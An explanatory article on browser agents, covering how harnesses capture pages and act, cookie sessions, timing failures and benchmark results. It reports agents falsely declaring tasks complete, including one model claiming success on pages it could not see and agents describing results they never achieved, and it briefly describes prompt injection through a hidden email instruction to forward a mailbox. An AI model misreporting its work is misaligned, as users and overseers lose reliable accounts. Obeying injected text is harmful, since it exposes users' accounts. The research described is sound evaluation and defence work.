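# Browser agents that act as the user: how they fail, how web pages manipulate them, and how websites respond

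## How a browser agent works inside a signed-in browser

A browser agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, connected to a web browser to carry out tasks on websites. The user types a request in plain language. The agent then opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and submits forms until it completes the task or stops without completing it. Jacob Bank, a Google vice president, used Chrome's agent to fill in a school-lottery form more than ten pages long, according to *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

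Earlier chatbots could search the web and summarise public pages. A browser agent can also work on pages that only a signed-in user can open, such as a mailbox, a shop account or an employer's internal dashboard. Much of this software offers no separate connection for AI systems. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic gives this as the reason for its browser agent, citing examples such as old internal systems and suppliers' portals.

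### The loop

The model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it can interact with a website only through the software around it, called the harness. The harness turns the current page into text or images for the model, and turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes.

Suppose a user is signed in to an online shop and asks the agent to change the delivery address to 14 Mill Lane. The harness captures the page on screen, the shop's front page, and sends it to the model with the request. The model returns a short command such as "click element 12", where element 12 is the link to the user's account. The browser performs the click and loads the account page, which the harness captures and sends to the model. The same cycle repeats as the model opens the address book and then clicks "Edit". On the address form, the model may return several commands at once to replace the street,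 correct the postcode and press "Save". The shop stores the new address and returns a page with a short success notice. The harness captures this page, which is the model's only evidence that the change went through. The model then issues a command to finish and writes the user a one-line report.

*Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's cycle into rendering the page, observing it, reasoning about the next action, and acting. Each cycle needs a full call to the model that includes the task history so far and the new page, so later steps take more computation than earlier ones. The loop ends when the model classifies the task as complete or impossible, or when the agent reaches a step limit.

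Wong and colleagues timed three research agents on 151 tasks from WebVoyager, a set of test tasks on live websites. At the median, the model took 4.7 seconds per step and the browser took 6.6 seconds. Whole tasks took between 30 seconds and two minutes and cost 20 to 50 cents in model fees. Because each step takes several seconds, the page can change after the agent captures it and before the agent clicks.

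An agent must decide what to do and then find the right element on the page. Practitioners call this second step "grounding". The median page in the same study had more than 212 links, buttons and form fields, and the agent usually needs only one of them. A model can correctly decide to press "Save" and still select the wrong button.

Commercial products also pause the loop so that the user can confirm an action. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists submitting web forms and modifying the user's data among the actions for which the agent "aims to ask" for confirmation. In the address example, the agent would stop before pressing "Save" and wait for the user.

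### How a page reaches the model

A harness can present a page to the model in three main ways. The choice determines which mistakes are possible, because even a very capable model cannot click a button that is missing from its input.

The most direct way to show a model a page is to send it text from the DOM, the browser's live tree of everything on the page. Most of this text is useless for the task. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial agent, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)". A person sees a label and a box, but the underlying code runs to more than 100 lines of nested containers and styling hooks, with the label, the box and the error message scattered among them. The extra text raises costs for every model and reduces accuracy more for weaker ones. When Wong and colleagues cut pages down to the region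 that held the answer, the share of correct answers rose from 26.1% to 42.7% for the small model Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 45.0% to 45.7% for GPT-4o, a stronger model of 2024.

DOM text also lacks most of what a person sees at a glance, such as which items are close together, which is largest, and which panel covers another.

The accessibility tree is a much shorter listing that browsers maintain for screen readers. It omits decoration and keeps each element's role, label and state. Vardanyan's weight field becomes two entries, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number. The agent fills in the box by giving its number and the text to type. The listing's quality depends on how well the site labels its elements, though. Well-known form builders leave the buttons that open date pickers and menus unlabelled, and many sites put help text at the end of the page without linking it to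 its field. If the listing doesn't show which layer is on top, the agent may try to click something behind an open dialog box.

A screenshot shows layers and layout as the user sees them, but it omits everything below the visible part of the page and doesn't list the page's elements. The model must therefore point to a position, which is hard when targets are small and close together. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI had just released. It often failed to pick the right day in a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide, and sometimes kept trying for several minutes. Some harnesses draw a numbered label on each clickable element so that the model can answer with a number, but on a dense calendar the labels overlap and hide the dates.

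Google Sheets, Figma and similar applications draw most of their interface on a single surface called a canvas. The individual cells or shapes on it are not elements in the DOM or the accessibility tree, so the agent can't find them in either kind of text listing and has to work from a screenshot.

Vardanyan combined the accessibility tree with occasional screenshots. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has access to both text and images. Its permissions, listed in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, include one for reading page text, one for clicking, typing and taking screenshots, and one for learning the screen size so that clicks land in the right place. Microsoft's Edge browser captures screenshots of the pages its agent works on, according to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*.

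Harnesses differ in what they give the model, so users can't reliably tell what it has read by looking at the page. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products on purpose-built pages in January and February 2026. All seven read text that the user would have to scroll to see. Only ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome also read elements that the page kept invisible. Edge's Copilot answered as though pages embedded inside other pages did not exist.

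### Cookies and sessions

A web server handles each request separately, so to recognise a visitor from one request to the next, it needs to maintain a continuing state called a session. When a user signs in, the server typically records the sign-in and sends the browser a long random value, which the browser stores as a cookie. The browser attaches that cookie to later requests to the site. The server uses the value to find the record and treats the request as coming from the account holder.

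The password, and any code sent to a phone, are needed only at sign-in. After that, the site uses the cookie to recognize the user. Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users a similar warning when the company retired Atlas, describing exported cookie and session files as sensitive data.

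When the agent in the address example presses "Save", the browser attaches the same cookie it would have attached for the user. The cookie identifies the session but doesn't show who or what clicked the button, so the web application "sees a valid session" (Hossen, 2026, *The Agent Clicks Approve*).

Many sites block requests forged by other websites by tying each submission to the genuine form, for instance with a secret value inside it. Hossen notes that a browser agent passes this check just as the user would, because it loads the genuine form and submits it. To tell the agent from the user, site operators have to look beyond the session, at traits of the browser, the network or the visitor's behaviour.

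Several vendors keep passwords away from the model. Google's password manager can sign the agent in without sharing the password with Gemini, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the password manager 1Password. These measures don't limit what the agent can do once the session is open, and in the address example the agent never needed the password.

### Origins, the same-origin policy and prompt injection

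A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as https), host name and port (the number that identifies a service on that host). Two pages on a shop's website normally share an origin, while the shop and the user's bank have different ones.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin reading or changing content from another. For example, it prevents code on a dubious website from reading a user's bank balance in a neighbouring tab. An agent is not a script on either page, and it may read a page on one origin and then act on another, which makes it a possible channel between sites that the browser otherwise keeps apart.

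Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to treat text in the content it reads as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a sentence in an email telling the agent to forward the rest of the mailbox. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the page as input, and has to work out which has authority.

### Where the browser runs

A browser agent's model and browser can run in different places. McNeal describes Chrome's auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate web pages, as a cloud-based tool. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the model runs in the cloud but its actions happen on the user's device. The two accounts are compatible, but the browser's location matters to a website, rather than the model's, because the browser makes the requests.

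| Where the agent works | Machine that contacts the website | Logins it uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the user's browser | The user's | The user's existing logins | Gemini in Chrome, Browse with Copilot in Edge |
| Extension in the user's browser | The user's | The user's existing logins | Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT's Chrome extension |
| Separate browser inside a desktop AI app | The user's | Its own, after the user signs in or imports cookies | ChatGPT desktop app, Claude Desktop |
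| Remote browser | The provider's | Its own, after the user signs in there | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Gemini Spark's remote browser |

To a website, an extension looks much like a built-in agent, because the requests come from the same machine with the same cookies. The two differ in who controls the browser. Microsoft controls Edge and blocks its own agent, Copilot, from parts of it. Copilot inherits the user's cookies, so it is already signed in, but it cannot open saved passwords, autofill data or the wallet while it is browsing. An extension has to request permissions from the browser, and the user grants them at installation.

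The separate browser inside a desktop app starts with no logins. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages and local development, and points users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing accounts. Users can add logins to a built-in browser later. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes an option to import cookies from the user's normal browser, site by site, with every site selected by default. The list labels banking and email sites and puts them first. Any login the user adds remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer.

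A remote browser sends its requests from the provider's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent can keep working after the user shuts their laptop, and that it uses none of the user's existing tabs, cookies or saved passwords. The user signs in through a secure form, and the resulting session stays on a machine they do not control until it expires or they clear it. OpenAI also warns that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may block the remote one. This difference in treatment is a legal issue as well as a technical one.

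A task can move from the user's local browser to a remote one partway through. Gemini Spark, Google's more general assistant, can use the local Chrome browser with the user's logins. If the user closes the device before the task is done, Spark may continue in a remote browser, where it has to stop and hand over to the user when a site asks for a sign-in.

### The main products in December 2026

Google has built its agent, auto browse, into Chrome, the browser that people already use. The feature launched in January 2026 for subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans and reached Android in May. On 3 December Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India. Google still calls the feature experimental and holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistaken purchases.

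OpenAI, by contrast, has replaced its own browser with several ways to browse through ChatGPT. It launched Atlas in October 2025 and announced in July 2026 that the browser would stop working on 9 August. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, described the change as more a reorganization than a retreat, since the desktop app took over Atlas's functions. ChatGPT users now have the app's built-in browser, the Chrome extension and the cloud browser, which OpenAI offers on its paid plans except the low-priced Go. Security studies that name Atlas therefore describe a retired product, although its successors raise the same design questions.

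Anthropic made the Claude in Chrome extension generally available on every paid plan in August 2026, after a pilot that began in 2025. By default, a second system now checks each action against the user's original request and blocks those that don't match, so Claude no longer needs the user's approval for every action. The extension runs only in Chrome on a computer, but Claude Desktop has a built-in browser that works regardless of which browser the user prefers.

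Microsoft sells browser agents to both consumers and companies. In August 2026, it was rolling out Browse with Copilot, formerly Copilot Actions, to US subscribers of Microsoft 365 Premium. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), reported in November that companies with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence could now use Copilot Cowork across several pages in Edge for Business, with charges based on use. Microsoft is also previewing separate browser windows in which other companies' agents can work under an employer's existing identity and security rules.

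Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its Comet browser in July 2025, three months before Atlas appeared. Comet has a built-in agent. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Comet in early 2026, it, like the other products in their study, read pages as the signed-in user would see them.

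## Why agents fail on pages that change

A browser agent's model works from a captured copy of a page. While it does so, scripts on the live page may load adverts, refresh prices or redraw lists, so an action that was correct for the copy can be wrong by the time the agent performs it.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this failure as a new case of an old security problem called "time of check to time of use". In the classic form, a program checks that it may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. With a browser agent, capturing the page is the check and clicking is the use.

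### The gap between capture and action

Jiang and colleagues take an example from the Forbes home page. Suppose an agent has to open an article there.

1. The harness captures the page soon after it appears, with the article's link in full view.
2. The model reads the screenshot and chooses to click at the link's position. A reasoning step like this typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.
3. Meanwhile, the site loads an advert that partly covers the link.
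4. The harness clicks at the chosen position. The advert is now on top, so the browser opens the advertiser's page.

A person would see the advert appear and wait or close it. The agent gets no sign of it until its next capture, which shows the wrong website.

Formally, let s<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page when the agent captures it and s<sub>u</sub> its state when the action executes. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong when s<sub>c</sub> ≠ s<sub>u</sub> and Bind(a, s<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(a, s<sub>u</sub>). The second condition excludes harmless changes, such as a clock ticking in the corner of the page.

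An agent can fail when a page changes between the time the agent reads it and the time it acts. A button may move, or a refreshed value may change what the same button does. In one test, the agent is allowed to buy a ticket only at $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 before the click lands. A one-time login code that was valid when the agent read it may also expire before the agent submits it. If the model always takes longer than the code lasts, every retry fails for the same reason.

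Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Seven of the agents click at screen coordinates, and they failed every time the layout changed. The other three, which address page elements directly, withstood every layout change because their clicks either reached the intended element or failed outright. None of the ten withstood changed values or expired codes. The purpose-built pages changed on a fixed schedule meant to catch agents in mid-decision, so the results show that the agents lack protection but don't measure how often ordinary pages cause these errors.

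Browsers give agents no standard way to pause a page while the model decides what to do, and they handle an agent's clicks and keystrokes like any other input.

### Element numbers that go stale

Agents that address elements directly can also act on the wrong one if the page changes before they click. The harness keeps a list that matches each element's number to a live element. Suppose number 10 is a "Cancel" button when the harness captures the page. A script then redraws that part of the page, the harness rebuilds its list, and number 10 becomes a "Delete" button. If the model answers "click 10" based on the old list, the agent deletes something when it meant to cancel.

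Vardanyan prevents this by adding a version to each element's number, so "1:10" means element 10 in the first capture. If the page is now on its second version, the harness refuses the click and sends the model a fresh listing. Giving every element a unique name would also work, but longer names add to the text the model has to process at every step.

In Vardanyan's harness, the model is told that each command takes three to five seconds and is encouraged to send several at once. On a form with 28 fields, this cut the time from 245 to 105 seconds. But by the time the last action in a batch runs, the page capture it relies on is older, and the earlier actions may have changed the form. Vardanyan therefore recommends batches only for steps that need no check in between, such as filling in independent fields.

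### Content that loads late

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, measured what slow and failing connections do to agents. WAREX is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent's browser and the website. It delays or replaces the responses that the tester selects and passes on the rest unchanged. Because neither the agent nor the website needs any modification, Kara and colleagues could add faults to three existing sets of tasks:

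- 660 tasks from WebArena, which uses self-hosted sites such as a forum and a shop's management system
- 112 tasks from REAL, which uses replicas of well-known sites such as Amazon and Uber
- 643 tasks from WebVoyager's live websites.

Because the main runs used the 2024 model GPT-4o, their results are now history, though newer tests with similar faults also found large losses.

In one condition, the proxy delayed JavaScript files by ten seconds, so some images and buttons looked broken or missing. This made almost no difference on WebVoyager, whose live sites load so many scripts that a few late ones have little effect. The delay had more effect on the simpler WebArena and REAL sites. A person would probably reload a page that looked broken. Over the 112 REAL tasks, an agent using GPT-4o reloaded 46 times, while one using GPT-OSS, a smaller model that received no screenshots, reloaded 15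 times.

Timing still causes trouble for newer models. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) exposed seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, to 42 kinds of everyday disturbance on websites and Android phones. Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, reduced the success rate by 35.3% relative to undisturbed runs, compared with 16.0% for visual disturbances.

The timing figure may overstate the problem for browser agents because it includes incoming calls and notifications on phones, which were among the most damaging disturbances. Each run was also limited to ten steps, so an agent that waited or reloaded a few times had few steps left for the task.

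### Menus, date pickers and embedded frames

Agents fail on some controls even when nothing else on the page moves. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) reports many such cases from building an agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites. The agent worked from screenshots and used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, throughout.

When a standard drop-down menu opens, the browser draws the list of options outside the page, so the list never appears in the agent's screenshot. In one of Han's tasks, the model clicked the same menu nine times and then abandoned it. Han added a command that sets the option directly and, if that fails, returns the list of available options. But menus that a site has built itself may ignore the standard command for choosing an option, as Vardanyan points out, so the agent has to click to open the menu and then click the option.

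Date pickers are also difficult because they require clicking very small targets, which ChatGPT Atlas often missed in Vardanyan's tests. Han's harness avoids the calendar where it can. If the page uses the browser's standard date field, the harness enters the date directly in the format the field requires.

Many sites also display charts and documents in an embedded frame, which is a separate page inside the main one. Han's clicks had no effect in some of these frames. In one check on a frame near the bottom of the screen, three ordinary clicks did nothing, but a click sent directly to the element worked.

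Frames also made successful clicks look like failures. Han's harness originally checked only the outer page for changes, so it reported "no detectable change" after a click that had worked inside a frame, and the model dropped an approach that was succeeding. Han changed the harness to monitor the frame as well and to send a direct click when an ordinary one had no effect. The agent then solved a dashboard task that it had failed in every earlier run.

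### Pop-ups and banners

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected failures from tasks that people had chosen themselves. The 98 participants submitted 109 tasks, compared two agents on each, and marked the steps that went wrong. The researchers chose three recurring problems to study more closely: CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out), pop-up banners, and going straight to a web address instead of searching first.

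Going straight to an address can leave the agent on a site that is harder to use than one a search would have found. Anupam and colleagues followed this up with 100 trivia questions, but the agents rarely skipped the search, so the results give little evidence of how much skipping it hurts performance.

Anupam and colleagues wrote 80 tasks for the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the banner in every task but closed it in only 7.5% of them. OpenAI's o4-mini detected it in 91% of tasks and closed it in 18% of those. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process screenshots, never detected it, yet reported 54% of its tasks as complete, more than any other model.

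Anupam and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 misled its users. This conclusion may be too harsh, because an agent that reads the page's text may still find headlines that a banner covers. The test recorded whether the model reported success but didn't check its answers.

Kara and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents usually coped with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. They then tested a deceptive pop-up that offered free bitcoin and had a large green button leading to an unrelated website. With GPT-4o, the agent clicked the button in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks. With two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-OSS, it clicked the button in 97 and 110 tasks, respectively.

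Kara and colleagues considered it best for the agent to stop and report a problem as soon as the pop-up appeared. GPT-4o did this in three tasks. In 88 others, it reported that the task was impossible only after the redirect. Some agents continued on the wrong site, and one typed "laptop" into the search bar of a prank website.

### Clicks that land in the wrong place

An agent that works from screenshots has to convert a position in an image into a position on the page. In Han's first full run, the screen was 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, but none of the 1,312 clicks fell to the right of pixel 1,440 or below pixel 810. The service that ran the model was shrinking each screenshot to about 1,440 by 810 pixels before passing it to the model. The model gave accurate positions on the small image, but the harness applied them unchanged to the full-size page, so every click landed at three-quarters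 of the intended distance from the left and top edges.

On the film site IMDb, for example, the model aimed for a "Movie" button at position (287, 400) in the small image. The button was at about (380, 530) on the page itself, but the harness clicked at (285, 396) and missed it. Han solved the problem by shrinking the screenshots before sending them and scaling the model's coordinates back up. The new version solved 20 of 24 tasks, up from 8. It contained other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the scaling fix.

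Typing failed in similar ways. Keystrokes go to whichever field is active, so after a slightly misplaced click the text ends up in the wrong field or disappears. According to the harness's instructions to the model, a line break at the end of the text would press Enter, but the harness never pressed it. This affected 79 of 356 typing commands. The result looked to the model like a search that returned nothing.

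Han's contest score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four submissions with the same model. The first submission already included the corrected click positions, so the rise came from later changes, such as better handling of frames and a higher step limit. Part of the rise came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Each score comes from a single run on live websites, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Even so, many of the failures Han traced looked like poor reasoning but were faults in the harness.

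### Error pages and false confirmations

An agent can also stop too early because it treats a temporary error as the outcome of the task. Kara and colleagues tested this by having WAREX wait ten seconds and then return a network error page. They expected a competent agent to refresh the page, as a person would. On WebArena, the agent often reported the task as impossible instead, and the average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to refresh after temporary errors, and did the same for server errors, where the website itself reports a fault.

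| Share of tasks completed with GPT-4o | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

An instruction to refresh the page "rather than using Google" almost fully restored WebVoyager's performance. The agent's harness normally sent it to Google after an error, which didn't help when the connection itself appeared to be broken.

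On REAL, the instruction made the agent keep trying for longer under network errors but did not make it more successful. The agent took 19.0 steps on average, about as many as in undisturbed runs, and completed 3.6% of tasks instead of 4.5%, a difference of one task out of 112.

A false success message causes the opposite error. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 519 tasks. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on a normal website and once on a version altered to make the task harder but still possible. The researchers then checked the data stored by the website and ignored the agent's own report.

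The alterations lowered the success rates of six agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but its success rate fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. On 140 of the tasks, people's first-try success rate fell by 10.0 points, from 76.4% to 66.4%.

The most damaging alteration made the website confirm a change that it had not saved. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this alteration. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request, received a false confirmation and finished at step five without checking the order.

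Yin and colleagues report that in 75% of the six agents' failed runs, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. This figure excludes some failed runs, most of which ended without the agent declaring them finished. Including them lowers the share to about two-thirds.

The six agents read the page as text. When Yin and colleagues gave three of the same models only screenshots, the models completed 6% to 16% of the altered tasks. They failed most often by repeating one action without making progress. A final check would not help such an agent much, because it first has to find controls that respond.

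Slow responses were among the less harmful changes in Yin and colleagues' test, but timing did the most harm in Wu and colleagues' study. Step limits may explain part of the difference, since Yin and colleagues allowed 40 actions per run and Wu and colleagues allowed only ten.

### Waiting, checking and changing approach

The simplest remedy is to wait for the page to settle before capturing it. Han's harness waits one to eight seconds after opening a page and continues as soon as the page stops changing. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) measures the effect of waiting in a system that turns plain-English instructions into automated tests of web applications. With pauses after steps such as opening a page or submitting a form, timing failures fell from 25% to 5% and overall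 success rose from 84% to 93%.

When a step follows a link, the same system loads the link's address directly instead of clicking, so it can't confuse similar links on the page. This cut navigation failures from 40% to 5%. The system takes the address from the page, unlike the agents that guess one.

Waiting doesn't help if the page changes while the model is generating its next action. Jiang and colleagues therefore recheck the page just before each action. While the model runs, two standard browser features record changes to the page's elements and their sizes. If a relevant change appears, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

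The check was tested on one of the ten agents, with ten runs of each of the 14 cases. The agent took a wrong action at least once in every case without the check, and never with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the model in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

The perfect score counts only wrong actions, so an agent that cancelled every click would also get it. Harmless updates such as rotating adverts can trigger the check, so an agent on a busy page might stop often. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close this gap with a conditional click, which would go ahead only if the target still matched the agent's description.

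Other checks come after the action. Han's harness compares the page before and after each step and sends the model a message if nothing has changed. On ten tasks in which the agent was stuck, the model acknowledged these messages but repeated the same actions and solved none of the tasks. Han concluded that the harness has to enforce limits itself. However, a crude rule that ended a task after six steps without any change saved no runs and stopped one that would have succeeded.

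For false confirmations, Yin and colleagues recommend that the agent reread the relevant information before it finishes. In the address example, it would reopen the address book and look for 14 Mill Lane instead of relying on the success notice. They didn't measure how much this would help.

When a check reveals a failure, the right response depends on the cause. Vardanyan instructs the model not to repeat a failed action but to try a different element or method. That makes sense when a menu ignores clicks, but after a temporary network error the agent should try the same page again. Han allows two reloads per task. The agent used them in five tasks, and reloading rescued two of those tasks and harmed none. Repeating a submission is riskier than reloading a page, since a second click on "Buy" could place a second order if the first one went through.

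Pasupuleti and colleagues combine both responses. If their system can't find an element, it tries up to three times, pausing longer each time. If an action fails, it tries another way of identifying the target. The system recovered from 67% of failed steps without human help.

Their 93% success rate is the share of 176 tests, on four applications, in which at least 80% of the steps worked. The rate falls to 71% if every step has to work. The stricter figure matters more to users because one missed step can make the whole task fail, as when an agent fills in a new address correctly but never saves it.

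## How often agents finish real tasks

Published success rates for browser agents range from under 10% to 97%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests, since a single model can score almost anywhere in the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of the tasks in *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and scored 33.5% in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026). In *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), it scored between 57.4% and 93.4% on three other sets of tasks.

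| Test | Typical task | GPT-5.4 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBench | Placing an order or submitting an application | 6.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Odysseys | Long research or planning across several sites | 33.5% | Jang and colleagues |
| WebTailBench v1.5 | Less common web tasks | 57.4% | Awadallah and colleagues |
| Online-Mind2Web | Everyday tasks on popular sites | 83.4% | Awadallah and colleagues |
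| WebVoyager | Looking up information | 93.4% | Awadallah and colleagues |

All five tests use live websites, but they differ in task length and in whether the agent only reads data or also changes it. Each research group also used its own harness. Other tests run on copies of websites that the researchers host themselves. These copies stay the same between runs, and the tester can check their databases directly. On live sites, a second language model, called the judge, usually reviews a record of the run and decides whether the agent completed the task.

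The benchmarks also define success differently. An agent that fills in a booking form but never submits it fails in ClawBench, but it passes in WebTailBench v1.5 if it would have had to make up the user's personal details to continue.

### ClawBench

ClawBench, published in April 2026, has 153 tasks on 144 live websites. The tasks include buying skincare products, applying for a job and creating a meeting poll. Zhang and colleagues collected task ideas from people, based on websites those people regularly use. They left out tasks that only involve looking something up and tasks that require an identity document or a code sent to a phone.

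To test purchases without buying anything, a person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would make it final, such as the one that places the order. When an agent later sends a matching request, software in the browser records the request's contents and blocks it before it reaches the website. The agent's earlier steps all happen on the real website.

The agent receives an invented user's address, CV, email account and payment card, along with instructions to proceed without asking for confirmation. It has 30 minutes per task, while the people who recorded the reference runs took a median of about four and a half minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each agent run with the human one and grades it as a pass or a fail.

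| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

On 68 of the 153 tasks, all eight models failed. GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because it quit early. It ended 85 of its runs itself and issued a median of four browser commands per run, compared with 61 for Sonnet 4.6. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it operates a website when it keeps trying.

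Human reviewers also judged every run by two of the models. They agreed with the judge on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs, including 47 successes, and on 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because they agreed only on GPT-5.4's failures. The judge passed 10 of its runs and the reviewers passed 13 others, so they disagreed on 23.

A pass also doesn't always mean that the agent tried to submit. The eight models' scores add up to 215 passes, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 runs. Some of the difference comes from the judging rules. For example, an agent can pass if it completes every step up to a phone check that it has no way to complete.

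Zhang and colleagues read 26 failed runs by Sonnet 4.6, the best model, to find out why it failed. Some runs failed for more than one reason, so the counts add up to 29.

| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The site's defences against bots | 8 |
| Stopping before the final submission | 7 |
| Getting stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Choosing the wrong product or version | 4 |
| Repeating actions on a changing page until time ran out | 3 |
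| Inventing details | 2 |

Bot defences and sign-up problems make up 13 of the 29 causes, so the score depends partly on whether websites let agents in. Stopping early was almost as common as being blocked. In one run, the agent put the right skincare products in the basket and reached the checkout, but the run ended while it was typing the delivery address.

At least one of the "wrong product" labels is doubtful. The user asked for a 20-piece box of chicken nuggets, and the agent chose one. The judge counted this as a mistake because the person in the reference run ordered two 10-piece boxes. The run would have failed anyway, since the agent never sent a valid order.

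### Changing data on simulated sites

ClawBench's tasks are difficult both because they run on live sites and because they change data. WebArena-Verified helps separate these two factors. It is a revised version of WebArena, the set of tasks on self-hosted sites that Kara and colleagues used in their tests of network faults, and it checks each task's outcome with a script.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, gives results for all 812 tasks. The company's largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, completed 274 of the 374 tasks that change data (73.3%) and 326 of the other 438 (74.4%). Without bot defences or real sign-up procedures, changing data was hardly more difficult than finding it. ClawBench's low scores therefore probably have more to do with live sites, and with the variety of forms on 144 of them, than with submitting data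 as such.

The number of sites involved mattered much more. NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of the tasks that stayed on one site but only 17 of the 48 (35.4%) that required it to carry information between sites.

### Online-Mind2Web

By the end of 2024, developers were reporting very high scores for web agents on the WebVoyager benchmark. Browser Use, which makes an open-source harness, claimed 89%. Xue, Qi and colleagues suspected that existing tests overstated agents' abilities, and in 2025 they introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites. Agents scored much lower on it than their developers had reported on WebVoyager. Apart from OpenAI's Operator, most of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

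Princeton's HAL team then ran its own tests, listed under *Online Mind2Web*. The best result came from GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, which completed 42.3% of tasks. GPT-5 completed 32.0% in another harness.

In 2026, Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft measured much higher scores, 57.7% for GPT-5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.4. They used the benchmark's official judge, but they replaced outdated tasks, used a hosted browser service that websites block less often, and reran tasks when a site still blocked it. The rise from 42.3% to 83.4% therefore reflects a better model, a different harness and better access to the sites. GPT-5's scores alone range from 32.0% to 57.7%, so results can differ widely even with the same model.

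The highest published figure, 97%, comes from Browser Use. The company measured it with its own internal evaluation, according to gentic.news, a site that ranks AI products. The same site lists Operator at about 61%. Because Browser Use sells the agent and decided what counted as success, its figure is weaker evidence than a score from an outside group or an official judge.

Scores can easily be inflated, so OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group behind the leaderboard, has published rules to limit this. An agent must start on the specified website, because a search engine might lead it to a site where the task is easier. The judge should see only what the agent did, not its final answer, because agents sometimes describe results they never achieved. Even under these rules, the official judge agrees with people on only 85.7% of runs. Its mistakes partly cancel out, so its success rates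 differ from the human ones by an average of 3.8 points.

### Why long tasks are harder

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and one failed step ruins the whole task, an agent completes n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 98%, it finishes about 36% of the time. To finish nine out of ten such tasks, it would need about 99.8% reliability per step.

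Odysseys tests tasks of this length. In one, the agent must price a Tesla lease in Los Angeles, find trailers for sale that someone could live in, and compare the costs with renting a home. Jang and colleagues assembled 90 of the 200 tasks from people's browsing histories and wrote 30 themselves. A language model drafted the other 80, and people reviewed them. Tasks average about six requirements, which the judge checks one at a time.

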